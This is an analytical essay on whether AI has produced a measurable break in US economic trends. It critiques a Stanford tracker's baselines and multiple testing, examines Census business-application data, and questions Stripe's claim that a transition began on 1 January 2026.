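The theoretical case for several of these is fairly strong. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed models in which AI can do essentially all work. They found that, under a wide range of assumptions, fully automating production would greatly raise growth and lower labor's share of income. But because the models describe full automation, they are less useful for predicting how large the early signs would be.

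### How the tracker reaches a verdict

The Lab first arranges each series so that a rise points toward transformation. It converts shares to logits, $\ln\left(\frac{x}{1-x}\right)$, because a share can't go above 100% and a straight trend line eventually would. It then goes through five steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model is $x_t = a + bt + u_t$, where the gap from the line, $u_t$, depends partly on earlier gaps: $u_t = \phi_1 u_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p u_{t-p} + e_t$. This is called an autoregressive model, and it allows for autocorrelation. The Lab uses the same data to choose $p$, the number of earlier gaps to include.
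2. Use the fitted model to simulate an artificial history, then fit the model again to that history. Repeating this many times (a bootstrap) shows how much the line could have differed by chance.
3. From each refitted model, simulate values for the years after 2019. As noted earlier, the Lab centers these on the line's value in 2010.
4. Take one-year moving averages of both the real data and the simulated values.
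5. Find where the real average falls among the simulated ones, and apply the cutoffs given earlier: the 20th percentile for "contradictory", the 80th for "mild" and the 95th for "strong".

The second step matters because a line fitted to about two decades of data is itself uncertain. Treating it as exact would make the simulated range too narrow, so ordinary values would too often look unusual.

These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

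| Indicator | Rating | The Lab's description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Continuing its upward trend |
| Software and R&D as a share of private nonresidential fixed assets | Strong | Continuing its upward trend |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | Elevated, but not decisively outside its historical range |
| Information processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to levels last seen in the early 2000s |
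| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Recovered since the pandemic and rising |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of spending on electronics, including suppliers | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
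| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral | Flat, and below its earlier peak |
| Growth in primary energy consumption | Neutral | Around its historical average |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists a slightly lower count as of May, about a month earlier: two strong indicators, three mild and seven with no evidence. The difference is the real interest rate, which an earlier version of the page rated neutral. The Lab describes the rate identically in both versions, so the rate had probably just moved past the 80th percentile. A single rating change like this is not much evidence of anything.

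### What the flat baseline does

The third step has the largest effect on the results. By 2026, a line that rises by $b$ a year is $16b$ above its 2010 value, so any series that has stayed on its old trend is $16b$ above the Lab's baseline.

Suppose a share has risen 0.2 percentage points a year since 1997, and its yearly averages typically stray from that trend by one point (a standard deviation). If the trend continues, the share will be about 3.2 points above its 2010 level in 2026. The cutoff for "strong" is only about 1.6 points above that level, if we ignore uncertainty in the fitted line, so the series would have a 94% chance of a strong rating. If it were measured against the extended trend instead, the chance would be 5%. Measured against its 2010 level, any series that rises by more than about a tenth of a standard deviation a year will, on average, reach the top rating by 2026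 without any break. This one would have reached it by 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

The Lab made its choice partly so that a persistent rise would count as evidence. It also wants a series that was falling before 2020 to count as evidence for transformation only after recovering to a higher level, and a series that was rising to count as evidence against only after dropping to a lower one. Nordhaus's simulation gives some support for counting persistent rises. In it, capital's share has to climb most of the way to 80% before the acceleration in growth is obvious, so the early stages would look like a long, steady rise. But many other causes would also produce such a rise, including ones that never lead to explosive growth.

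For growth rates, a flat baseline works better than an extended trend line. If the line fitted to a growth rate falls from 3% in 1997 to 1% in 2019, extending it gives 0.4% in 2026 and zero in 2030. Growth of 1.8% in 2026 would then look like a major acceleration, even though it only matches the line's value in 2010.

Something similar probably explains why the Lab finds nothing unusual in labor productivity, while other economists think it has picked up. The recent growth that Syverson reports is clearly faster than in the 2010s, but it stands out much less against a trend line fitted from 1997, because that window includes most of the 1995–2004 boom.

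Extending the trends would change the tracker's results in both directions. The two strong indicators would probably become neutral, since the Lab says both are continuing their historical trends. Information processing equipment might move up from mild. Its share of business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and then recovered, so a line fitted to 1997–2019 probably slopes down, and recent values would be further above it. Of these three series, only this one has clearly changed direction, but it did so around 2015, before generative AI.

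When testing whether something changed on a particular date, the extended trend is usually the right baseline for a level or a share, and a flat baseline is usually safer for a growth rate. Publishing both would take little extra work. If a series departs only from the flat baseline, it has moved a long way since 2010, but its trend may not have changed.

### Where to end the window, and what to do about the pandemic

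The fitting window should end before the suspected change, because otherwise the baseline absorbs part of it. Suppose growth sped up at the start of 2023 and an analyst fits a straight line to yearly data through 2025. The baseline would absorb about a fifth of the 2026 excess over the earlier trend if the data start in 1997, and more than two-thirds if they start in 2019.

If the window instead ends too early, everything that happens after it counts as a departure. The Lab's window ends in 2019, so the pandemic can't distort its trends, but any lasting effect of the pandemic could raise its ratings. This is a concern for productivity. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

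Keeping 2020–2022 in the window and treating those years like any others is worse. If a series ran 30% above trend in those three years and then returned to normal, a line fitted to 1997–2025 would put the 2026 baseline about 10% too high, hiding a real 10% rise in 2026. A temporary slump would put the baseline too low and produce an apparent rise where there was none. The extra volatility would also make ordinary noise look larger than it is, so the test would miss more real breaks.

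Leaving out 2020–2022 solves the problem only if the series went back to its old path. Suppose it jumped 30% in 2020 and stayed there, growing at its old rate. A single trend line fitted to 1997–2019 and 2023–2025 would capture only about half the jump, so the series would appear to be 14% above its baseline in 2026 even though nothing had changed since 2020. Allowing the line a different level after the pandemic, with the same slope, fixes this.

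The table below compares some of these options. The middle column is the standard error of the 2026 baseline, as a multiple of the standard deviation of the yearly noise. These values are for independent noise, and autocorrelation would generally make the real errors larger.

| Baseline for 2026 | Error | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997–2019, held at its 2010 value | 0.22 | Counts old trends as evidence |
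| 1997–2019, extended | 0.60 | Counts lasting effects of the pandemic as departures |
| 2010–2019, extended | 1.31 | Same, and imprecise |
| 1997–2019 and 2023–2025, one line | 0.44 | Misleading if the pandemic changed the level |
| 1997–2019 and 2023–2025, separate levels | 0.58 | Absorbs part of any effect AI had in 2023–2025 |
| 2023–2025, extended | 1.53 | Three observations can barely establish a trend |

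The flat baseline is the most precise because 2010 is close to the middle of the Lab's window, where a fitted line has the least uncertainty.

To test Stripe's date of 1 January 2026, I would use a baseline with one growth rate but separate levels before and after the pandemic. This is about as precise as extending the pre-pandemic line, and it keeps a jump in 2020 from being counted as a change in 2026. It assumes that the pandemic didn't change the growth rate. An analyst could check this by seeing whether 2023–2025 follow the old slope, though three years can reveal only a large difference. Monthly data would help, but less than the same number of independent observations would, because neighboring months are correlated.

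The same baseline would be a poor choice for testing whether AI has changed the economy since ChatGPT's release. For that test, the window has to end by late 2022, and the analyst has to deal with the pandemic some other way, such as by comparing industries that use AI a lot with industries that don't.

### How long to average

Averaging reduces noise but dilutes a recent change. If the noise is independent from month to month, the best average covers exactly the months since the suspected change. A shorter average leaves out useful data, and a longer one includes months from before the change.

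A one-year average is reasonable for routine tracking because it includes every season once, but it is slow to detect a change. Three months after a lasting rise, its signal-to-noise ratio is half that of a three-month average. After ten months, its ratio is 9% lower than that of a ten-month average.

The tracker's July update could therefore provide very little evidence about a change in January. The latest quarterly output figures at the time covered January to March, so only one of the four quarters in the average came after Stripe's date. Suppose that one-year averages of output growth normally have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. A rise of about 2.5 points would be enough for a strong rating once a full year of data was available, but in July the rise would have had to be about 10 points. The neutral rating for output growth is thus evidence against a huge acceleration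 at the start of 2026, but compatible with a smaller one that would still be historic.

A shorter average would have been more sensitive. But the analyst needs to choose the length in advance, because trying several lengths and reporting the most striking result causes extra false alarms, just as searching for a break date does.

### Watching many series at once

The Lab applies the cutoffs to each indicator separately and describes no correction for tracking twelve of them. If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, each would have a 20% chance of scoring mild or higher. On average, 2.4 of the twelve would score that high, and the chance of at least one scoring strong would be 46%.

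The actual number is six. Under the same assumptions, six or more would occur only 2% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a change than it appears, because two of the six are the strong indicators, whose ratings the flat baseline can explain without any break. Excluding them leaves four out of ten, and chance alone would produce at least four about 12% of the time.

The indicators also aren't independent. Output growth and the two measures of productivity growth tend to rise together, and the three asset shares have components in common. Correlation doesn't change the expected count of 2.4, but it makes unusually high and low counts more likely. As an extreme case, suppose the tracker had only five independent parts: the three growth rates, the three measures of capital's share, the three asset shares, the two energy series and the interest rate. If the indicators within each part always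 scored the same, the chance of six or more scoring mild or higher would be 12%, not 2%. They don't always score the same, so the true chance is probably between 2% and 12%.

A simple correction is to divide the acceptable rate of false alarms by the number of series. To keep the chance of any false "strong" rating below 5%, the Lab would have to raise the cutoff from the 95th percentile to about the 99.6th. This correction works however the series are correlated, but it makes real changes harder to detect and is poorly suited to a transformation that should affect many series moderately at first.

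I think counting is better here. The analyst would simulate all twelve series together, drawing the shocks for every series from the same historical years to preserve how they moved together. The simulations would show how often six or more series score mild or higher when nothing has changed. This would work best with baselines that don't raise scores for old trends, since otherwise the count would still be too high. Because the Lab updates the tracker monthly, the rule would also need to allow for repeated checks, as the monitoring boundaries of Chu and colleagues do.

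These corrections all require knowing how many series an analyst looked at. Firm creation, the only example in Stripe's letter, is on neither Nordhaus's list nor the Lab's. It may still be a good indicator, but an analyst who chooses among 20 independent series after seeing the data would have a 64% chance of finding at least one above its 95th percentile, even if nothing had changed.

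## Has the rate of firm creation broken from its trend?

Americans applied to start businesses at a clearly higher rate in 2026 than in 2021–2024. But the number of applicants who seem likely to hire anyone has hardly changed, and most of the rise in applications came during 2025, before the date in Stripe's letter. Whether the rate of firm creation has broken from its trend therefore depends a lot on the measure and the baseline.

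### What the public measures count

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* counts requests for tax numbers as business applications, except those for trusts, estates, tax liens and a few other purposes. Applying is free and doesn't oblige anyone to start a business, so most applications never lead to a firm with a payroll. The count also misses some real businesses, because a sole owner without employees can usually file taxes under a Social Security number instead of requesting a separate tax number.

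| Measure | What it counts | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business applications | Requests for a tax number, mainly for business purposes | About two weeks |
| High-propensity applications | Requests from corporations, from applicants who say they are hiring, or in industries where new businesses often hire | About two weeks |
| Applications with planned wages | High-propensity requests that give a date for the first wages | About two weeks |
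| Projected formations | A forecast of how many of a month's applicants will have a payroll within four quarters | About two weeks |
| Actual formations | Applicants who did have a payroll within four quarters | Three to four years |
| Business Dynamics Statistics (Census Bureau) | New firms with employees in mid-March | Roughly two years |
| Business Employment Dynamics (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | New workplaces with employees | About eight months |
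| Businesses without staff (Census Bureau) | Tax returns from businesses with no employees | Roughly two years |
| State filings | Companies that owners register with a state | About two weeks |

To project formations, the Bureau uses the details on each form to estimate the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the applicant will hire, and adds up the probabilities for all $N$ applications:

$$\text{projected formations} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{p}_i$$

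If 100 applications each have a 5% chance of leading to a firm that hires, they add five firms to the projection. A surge in applications from people who are very unlikely to hire therefore barely raises the projection.

The U.S. Census Bureau learns how many business applicants became employers only years after they apply. *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) gives actual formations only for applications up to December 2022, because the Bureau's payroll records ended in 2023. On this schedule, the Bureau won't have the count for January 2026 applicants until around the end of 2029.

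Two other programs count employers directly. The Business Dynamics Statistics count firms, while the Business Employment Dynamics also count workplaces. A second shop opened by an existing company is a new workplace but not a new firm. The workplace figures come out sooner, but when the Richmond Fed (2026) used them around the start of March, they ended in the second quarter of 2025. With a similar delay, they can now cover only a quarter or two after Stripe's date.

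State filings are the broadest measure. They include holding companies and businesses that never request a tax number, and one person can register several companies.

### How the baseline changes the answer

The rate of firm creation had been falling for decades before the pandemic. *The Great Labor Opt Out* summarizes a 2014 paper by Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues, who found that the startup rate fell from around 12% in the late 1980s to under 8% in the years after the Great Recession. *High-Propensity Business Applications*, a FRED series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows an average of about 128,700 applications a month in 2006, 96,900 in 2010 and 110,200 in 2019.

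They then fell to 79,254 in April 2020 and jumped to 184,256 in July. Afterwards they stayed at around 140,000–150,000 a month, well above the old level (Abraham, Hassler and colleagues, 2024, *The Changing Nature of Entrepreneurship in the U.S.*).

Total applications also jumped and then leveled off. They averaged 292,344 a month in 2018–2019, according to *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026). Annual totals in FRED's *Business Applications* work out to about 441,200 a month in 2021–2024, with no growth over those four years. The monthly average then rose to roughly 525,000 in the first ten months of 2026.

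The table below compares those ten months with both periods. The figures for planned wages come from FRED's *Business Applications with Planned Wages*.

| Series | Monthly average, Jan–Oct 2026 | Compared with 2018–2019 | Compared with 2021–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applications | about 525,000 | +80% | +19% |
| High-propensity | 147,400 | +33% | −1% |
| With planned wages | 35,950 | −12% | −28% |

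Measured against a 2021–2024 baseline, which excludes the pandemic jump, applications have risen 19%. This is well outside the normal range, since the yearly averages in 2021–2024 were all within about 4% of the overall average. The break from trend looks much larger with a baseline that ends in 2019, but almost two-thirds of that larger rise had already happened by 2021–2024, and most of it came in 2020, well before ChatGPT.

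For high-propensity applications, the later baseline removes the rise completely. The earlier one gives very different answers depending on where it starts. If these applications had kept growing as they did from 2010 to 2019, by 1.4% a year, the 2026 figure would be 21% above trend. If the comparison starts in 2005, before the Great Recession, the trend slopes down and the same figure is 42% above it. (The Bureau also used a different definition for the years before 2012 and rescaled the results to fit.)

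The baseline recommended earlier, which uses one growth rate but separate levels before and after the pandemic, gives a similar result to a comparison with the 2021–2024 average. High-propensity applications are now about 5% below a trend that grows 1.4% a year from their 2021–2024 level. For total applications to be on trend, the trend would have to rise about 5% a year from the start of 2023, and there is no sign of such growth in 2021–2024.

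Some published comparisons start from a date that makes AI's effect look larger. *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites the trading firm Citadel Securities for the figure that applications have risen 24% since ChatGPT launched. That launch was at the end of 2022, the lowest of the four plateau years. Applications in 2024 were still only about 2% above their 2022 level, so nearly all of the 24% rise came more than two years after the launch. The launch date is therefore a poor starting point, though AI could still be the cause, since the tools improved a lot in that time.

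Duprey notes that applications rose 33%, from 385,555 in January 2025 to 513,819 that September. However, January was unusually weak. The September figure was 16% above the average for the last quarter of 2024.

### When did the latest rise begin?

Stripe's economists date the renewed rise to late 2024, but early 2025 looks like a better starting point because the quarterly averages show that applications fell before rising again.

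| Period | Average applications per month |
| --- | --- |
| October–December 2024 | 443,200 |
| January–March 2025 | 424,400 |
| April–June 2025 | 453,300 |
| July–September 2025 | 486,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 510,200 |
| January–March 2026 | 505,700 |
| April–June 2026 | 523,800 |

Applications rose fastest between the first and last quarters of 2025, growing 20%. In the first quarter of 2026, the first after Stripe's date, they fell by about 1%. They rose again in the spring and reached 575,501 in July. In October there were 501,609 applications, down 6.0% from September, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* of 12 November. It's too early to tell whether this is a level shift, a growth break or a surge that is already fading, for the reasons given earlier about breaks near the end of a series.

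January 2026 is also an awkward month to test. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, December 2025* (2026) warns that the tax agency's online application system was down from 30 December to 5 January. Some people presumably applied in January instead of late December. Applications rose 6% between the two months, but the outage may partly explain both the December low and the January recovery. The two months averaged about 511,500 applications, almost the same as the monthly average for the last quarter of 2025.

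State filings don't suggest a break on 1 January either. Registered Agents Inc. (2026), a company that files incorporation papers for clients, counted 545,613 new businesses in January 2026, only 1% more than a year earlier. The company's later *Business Formation Report* (2026) gives a total of 5.31 million for the year through September, up 16%. Together these figures imply that filings from February to September were about 18% higher than a year earlier, so if something changed in 2026, it was probably after January.

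High-propensity applications show a small step up at Stripe's date. They averaged 140,700 a month from February to November 2025 and 147,400 from January to October 2026, a rise of 5%. Every month of 2026 so far has been above every month of 2025. This is the best public evidence for Stripe's date, but the new level is still slightly below the 2021–2024 average, so the rise may just be a recovery from a weak year.

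The step could also come from the way the Bureau processes the data. Each year it revises the industry codes for the previous five years, and these codes help determine which applications are high-propensity. It revised the 2025 codes in February 2026 but has not yet revised those for 2026, so the figures on either side of 1 January aren't quite comparable. The next annual update should show whether the step remains after the 2026 codes are revised.

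### More applicants, but few more employers

The Census Bureau projects that 27,867 of October's applicants, about 5.6%, will have a payroll within four quarters. The average since 2005 is 10.2%, according to Finder, a personal finance site. Recent growth in applications has added little to the projection. The Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) release for July reports that applications rose by about 43,000, or 8.1%, from June to July, while projected formations rose only 0.7%. That is about 200 more employers, or one for every 200 extra applications.

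The Richmond Fed is more optimistic and expects the rise in applications since early 2025 to produce more businesses with staff, because new workplaces have historically moved closely with applications. That relationship was a reasonable guide when the mix of applicants was stable, but applicants who are unlikely to hire now account for most of the growth. The Bureau's projection adjusts for the mix, so it is probably the better guide.

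The projection could still be wrong. The Bureau can compare its estimates with actual hiring only for people who applied by the end of 2022, so it has almost no evidence about how applicants behave in the era of generative AI. The projection is too high if founders now use AI to do work they would once have hired for, and too low if AI helps more small ventures survive and grow. The Bureau doesn't publish a margin of error for the projection.

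*The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026), an analysis by Stripe's economists, also found that high-propensity applications were roughly stable over the 18 months to June 2026 while total applications surged. That is accurate, but they were stable partly because two opposite changes happened to largely cancel out. Between February–July 2025 and January–October 2026, applications with planned wages fell 18%, while all other high-propensity applications, which qualify because of their industry, their legal form or a stated intention to hire, rose 16%.

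The number of applications with planned wages also fell suspiciously fast, from 44,071 in July 2025 to 36,934 in September, and has stayed near the new level since. In October 2026 it was 34,131, lower than in any month on record except March and April 2020. Hiring plans might have changed that fast, but a change in how people fill in the form would look the same in the data.

The stability of the high-propensity series also depends on a recent change in its definition. In late 2025, the Bureau noticed a spike in applications from corporations that said they sold goods online. Such applicants had rarely hired anyone in the past, so in February 2026 the Bureau removed them from the whole series, including past months. This lowered the figure for November 2025 from about 179,000 to 143,355. Data downloaded in December 2025 would have shown a surge in likely employers that was gone three months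 later.

The Bureau's reason for removing the category is sound if these applicants behave as similar ones did in the past, though removing it just after it surged could look like a way to make the surge disappear. Applications with planned wages provide a partial check. The new definition hardly affected them (the December 2025 figure went from 36,806 to 36,648), and they show no surge either.

Ordinary revisions matter much less. The Bureau first reported 578,926 total applications for July 2026, in data that FRED published in August, and has since lowered the figure by 0.6%.

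### What this means for output and jobs

A break in applications alone would have a small direct effect on the economy. The excess over the 2021–2024 average is about 84,000 applications a month, or a million a year. If half of these became active businesses and each added $30,000 a year to national output, each year's new businesses would add $15 billion, about 0.05% of a $30 trillion economy. This estimate could be too high, because many founders move work from an employer to their own business, which raises output only if they produce more than before.

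A break in the creation of employer firms would matter more for jobs. If projected formations had risen 19%, as applications did, there would be about 67,000 more new employers a year. If each had five employees, they would provide about 335,000 jobs. That is only 0.2% of total payrolls, but more than a third of the 900,000 jobs the US added in the year to October 2026, by Duprey's figures. Closures and jobs lost at competitors would reduce the gain.

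Citadel argues that AI lowers the revenue a business needs to be viable, because a founder can use it for accounting, marketing and customer service instead of hiring specialists. If so, AI should increase applications without increasing the number of employers. The argument is plausible, but it makes the employer series a poor test, because people would probably have cited a rise in employers as evidence of AI's effect too.

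Citadel also roughly estimates that the growing number of new businesses offsets the smaller staff at each one. This seems doubtful, because total hiring can hold up only if the number of new employers rises, and neither planned wages nor the Bureau's projections suggest that it has.

A better test of the argument would be whether businesses without staff earn more in total, and whether more of them survive. The tax data needed to check this for 2026 will probably arrive in about 2028. Until then, the applications show only that more people are taking the first step toward starting a business, and AI may have made that step easier.

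Duprey thinks AI is the most likely reason for the boom but also points to economic anxiety. Consumer sentiment was 48.0 in October, down from 53.6 a year earlier, while unemployment was only 4.1%. People who have jobs but feel insecure might well set up a cheap second source of income, with or without AI.

### Fraud, pandemic loans and changed thresholds

Pandemic loans explain part of the 2020–2021 jump better than they explain the current rise. A business needed little more than a tax number to apply for a Paycheck Protection Program loan, so people had a reason to request a tax number even if they weren't planning a real business. High-propensity applications fell 10% between May and June 2021, just after the program stopped accepting applications, which fits this explanation. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that no comparable federal subsidy exists now. The loans could also have inflated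 the 2021–2024 baseline and made the 2026 rise look too small, but leaving out 2021 lowers the baseline by less than 1%.

Fraud is harder to rule out, because people can use a tax number for many dishonest purposes unrelated to federal loans, such as opening accounts for shell companies. Tedeschi and colleagues reply that recent sign-ups on Stripe reach substantial sales faster than earlier ones did. This shows that some of the new businesses are real, but people who request a tax number and never sell anything are unlikely to appear in Stripe's data.

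The late-2025 spike in online retail is the clearest reason for caution. Marketplace's *New retail business applications are up, according to Census data* (2025) reported the jump in November and warned that the data were messy. In December, applications from corporations fell 22% and retail applications fell 21%. The two-day outage at the end of the month probably doesn't explain such large drops on its own. This sudden rise and fall looks more like a scheme, a rule change or a fashion among online sellers than the gradual spread of a useful tool. The corporations that the Bureau removed from the high-propensity series could account for at most slightly more than a third of November's excess over the 2021–2024 average. They can't explain why total applications rose further in the summer of 2026, after retail had cooled.

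State tax changes could explain some of the growth in state filings. Missouri, which had exempted capital gains from its income tax, had 83% more filings in September 2026 than a year earlier. Over the same period, filings fell 5% in Florida, the state with the most filings, and 9% in Arizona. Registered Agents Inc. found that four states produced more than 40% of the national increase. AI tools are available in every state, so they can't explain these differences on their own.

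The changed Census thresholds affect a different measure, the number of solo businesses with high incomes. Until 2022, the Bureau assumed that any business with revenue above a set limit must have employees, and it reclassified solo businesses that passed the limit. It then raised the limits, and the number of high-earning solo businesses in its statistics rose sharply. Any chart of these businesses that spans the change therefore includes a jump caused by the new limits. Application counts are unaffected because they come directly from tax forms.

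Business registrations have also risen abroad. Tedeschi and colleagues report increases since 2017 of roughly 40% in Australia, 70% in Finland and 80% in France, so the US rise is unlikely to be only a quirk of American tax numbers or loan programs. But these increases average about 4%, 7% and 8% a year over the eight years to 2025, and ChatGPT came out five years into that period, so much of the growth could predate generative AI. Marginal Revolution's *New Business Formation is Surging* (2026) notes that much of France's record total comes from micro-entrepreneurs, who use a simplified status for small solo businesses. The French figures, like the US total, are therefore weak evidence about firms with staff.

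The more relevant finding is that growth picked up across these countries in 2025, as it did in the US. A common cause is plausible, and AI is a good candidate, but so are online selling and a wider shift toward side businesses. A total increase since 2017 combines the 2025 pickup with the older growth. To separate them, an analyst would have to fit a trend to each country's registrations before 2025 and allow for the pandemic, as with the US data.

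## Can one company's figures show that a transition began on 1 January 2026?

Far more businesses joined Stripe in early 2026 than a year before, and the rise is probably too large to be noise. But the figures can't show that a transition in the wider economy began on 1 January. Stripe would have seen much the same rise if it had won a larger share of new firms. It also chose the date loosely.

### How January 1st became the date

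Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, said on the talk show TBPN on 24 February 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" people would look back on the first quarter of 2026 as the first of the singularity (date from TBPN Digest, *Stripe Collison brothers reveal 34% growth, tender offer*, 2026). But his evidence came from the year before. CEOInterviews' *Patrick Collison on AI singularity* quotes him describing "a phase transition in 2025", with more businesses signing up and each doing better on average.

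At Stripe's conference on 29 April, Collison announced "day 119 of the singularity" and showed the chart with the "parabolic rise" in new firms. Collison said the framing was tongue in cheek, "but only a bit". Later that day Collison told Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Stripe had "kind of arbitrarily decided that the singularity started on January 1st". Stripe's transcript, *A conversation with Sam Altman*, confirms reports that Collison called the date arbitrary. Collison also said that several of Stripe's metrics had started to inflect "late last year, beginning of this year".

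Collison told TBPN on 30 April that 71% more new businesses had joined Stripe in the first quarter than a year earlier. Sign-ups in March alone were up almost 100%, according to CEOInterviews. If March was up 95%, and sign-ups were about equal in each of the first three months of 2025, then January and February were up about 59% on average. The sharpest rise would then have come in March. Much of the 71% could also have built up during 2025, since steady growth of 4.6% a month would give the same yearly increase without any break.

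By 19 August, Stripe had turned the half-joke into company policy, telling investors in a letter that it had "since been operating on that basis". A spokesperson confirmed to Payments Dive that the letter was authentic. The letter gives no count of new firms, no baseline, no time window and no test. Contaldi's study of arXiv papers, by contrast, sets out the data, the model and the dates it searched. FT Alphaville, a Financial Times blog, objected that the letter discusses the singularity almost entirely in terms of company formation, while AI's effects on productivity and employment are barely visible.

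### What Stripe has published elsewhere

Stripe's other publications are more careful and include some of the missing information, but none combines a count of new firms, a baseline longer than one year and data for 2026.

| What Stripe released | Count of new firms | Baseline | Covers 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August letter | None | None | Yes |
| Growth in sign-ups | None | One earlier year | Yes |
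| Atlas review of 2025 | Yearly, for Atlas only | Mostly one earlier year | No |
| Revenue by cohort | None | Earlier cohorts | No |
| Index of software revenue | None | Trend before early 2026 | Yes |

Carey's *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025* reports that 23,000 companies incorporated through Atlas that year. It also cites outside figures from Delaware's Division of Corporations, which recorded a 28% rise in new C corporations, the legal form that venture-backed startups usually take. The rise averaged 41% in the latest six months. If those months were roughly the second half of 2025, growth in the first half was around 15%. Delaware incorporations therefore seem to have sped up around the middle of 2025, well before Stripe's date.

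The cohort figures compare businesses by the year they joined. Stripe said in February that its 2025 cohort had grown around 50% faster than its 2024 cohort. Tedeschi and colleagues measured the share of businesses that reached $1 million in revenue within a year of going live. It was roughly 30% higher for the 2025 cohort than for the 2023 cohort, and three times as high as for the 2019 cohort.

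Together, the two comparisons imply that the share rose about 23% a year between the 2019 and 2023 cohorts, but only 14% a year after that. The true slowdown may be smaller, because businesses that joined after June 2025 hadn't completed a full year when the post came out. The figures still show no sign of acceleration, and they don't cover businesses that joined in 2026.

The closest thing to a proper test is an index of revenue at firms that sell software by subscription. *The SaaSpocalypse was more like a RenaiSaaS* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracks weekly payments to about 72,000 such firms, excluding AI companies. The index grew 14% in the last eight months of 2025 and 21% in the next eight. By September it was 4% above the trend it had followed before a sell-off in software shares early in the year.

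This is some evidence of a change around the turn of the year. But a second version of the index, based on the median software firm, had only returned to its old trend. Growth at firms less than a year old had already begun to rise sharply in mid-2025.

Tedeschi describes the index as following the same businesses over time, so that Stripe's market share doesn't affect it from week to week. A method appendix that came out in November, in Tedeschi (2026), in *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, lets outsiders check this. Both indices multiply two ratios each week and take the square root. The first ratio compares this week's payments with last week's for businesses active last week. The second does the same for businesses active this week. A business with no payments in one of the weeks counts as zero for that week. Before the AI index's cap on very large companies, this works out to

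$$\text{weekly growth factor} = \sqrt{\frac{C_t}{C_{t-1}} \times \frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}}$$

where $C$ is payments to businesses active in both weeks and $P$ is payments to all of them. The second fraction includes newcomers. If continuing businesses had no growth and newcomers added 2% to total payments, the index would rise about 1%.

The effect is probably small in most weeks, since new businesses start small and others leave. Existing customers can cause a bigger problem by moving more of their payments to Stripe, which the index counts as growth. John Collison told Axios (2026) that Microsoft had shifted a "significant fraction" of its volumes to Stripe. Even so, these indices are far better evidence than the letter, because anyone who reads the method can find such problems and estimate how much they matter.

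### A growing share can look like a growing economy

The number of new firms on a platform is the number of new firms in the economy, $N$, times the platform's share of them, $s$. Growth on the platform therefore has two sources:

$$1 + g_{\text{platform}} = (1 + g_s)(1 + g_N)$$

If the platform's share of new firms rises from 20% to 25%, its count rises 25% even if the economy produces no more firms than before. The count alone can't distinguish a larger share from an increase in new firms.

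Stripe's count may also include firms that aren't new. SiliconANGLE's *Agentic opportunity* (2026) describes the April chart as showing new companies using Stripe's payment tools, and a ten-year-old shop that switched from a competitor might be counted as one of them.

In the first quarter of 2026, sign-ups on Stripe rose 71%, while US business applications were 19% higher than a year earlier. If all of Stripe's customers were American, sign-ups per application would have risen about 44%, and by more in March, when sign-ups nearly doubled. In October, applications were about 7% above the 2025 monthly average, based on PYMNTS's annual total of 5.6 million. If Stripe's sign-ups were still double their 2025 level by then, sign-ups per application would have risen about 87%.

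These comparisons are rough, because 57% of Stripe's new businesses in 2025 were outside the US. If its US sign-ups grew exactly as fast as US applications in the first quarter, sign-ups in other countries would have had to grow about 110% for total growth to reach 71%. Foreign registration data through 2025 show no sign that the number of new firms was about to double. A rise in Stripe's share, in the US or abroad, therefore probably explains a large part of its growth.

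The company's statements about Delaware, which seem to show such a rise, use different denominators. Carey gives Atlas's share as one in five C corporations. The annual letter, quoted in a16z's *Still increasing the GDP of the internet*, puts it at 25% of all Delaware corporations, and the August letter at over a quarter of all Delaware "incorporations". C corporations are only one kind of corporation, and "incorporations" may include limited liability companies, which Atlas also forms.

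If the denominators did match, Atlas would grow 60% if its share rose from 20% to 25% while the Delaware total rose 28%, and nearly half of that growth would come from the higher share. Delaware is also an imperfect guide to American startups. Only 56% of Atlas startups are based in the US, and Carey notes that many European founders incorporate in Delaware to reach American investors.

Stripe could largely solve the share problem by taking a random sample of newly registered firms each month and checking how many join Stripe within, say, six months. If that proportion rises, Stripe is gaining share. If it stays flat while sign-ups from new firms rise sharply, more firms are probably starting.

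Other platforms have the same problem. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, reports in *The Entrepreneur Effect* (2026) that economic activity generated by its ecosystem has risen 110% since 2022, and presents this as part of a worldwide rise in entrepreneurship. Some of the increase may come from that, but Shopify would also report a large rise if existing shops switched to its software.

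### AI can bring Stripe customers without creating firms

Stripe's customers are not a random sample of businesses. The Stripe letter acknowledges this by listing "selection effects" among the reasons they grow faster than the economy, since innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. The new firms it counts are not a random sample either, because Stripe is especially popular with software and AI startups, the businesses that coding tools help most.

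AI may also be changing who chooses Stripe. According to the letter, coding agents favor the same things as developers, including "frictionless setup", so a product built for developers suits agents too. If an agent sets up Stripe for a founder who would otherwise have used a competitor, AI has added a sign-up at Stripe without adding a firm. Evidence that AI caused Stripe's surge would therefore not by itself show that AI raised the rate of firm creation.

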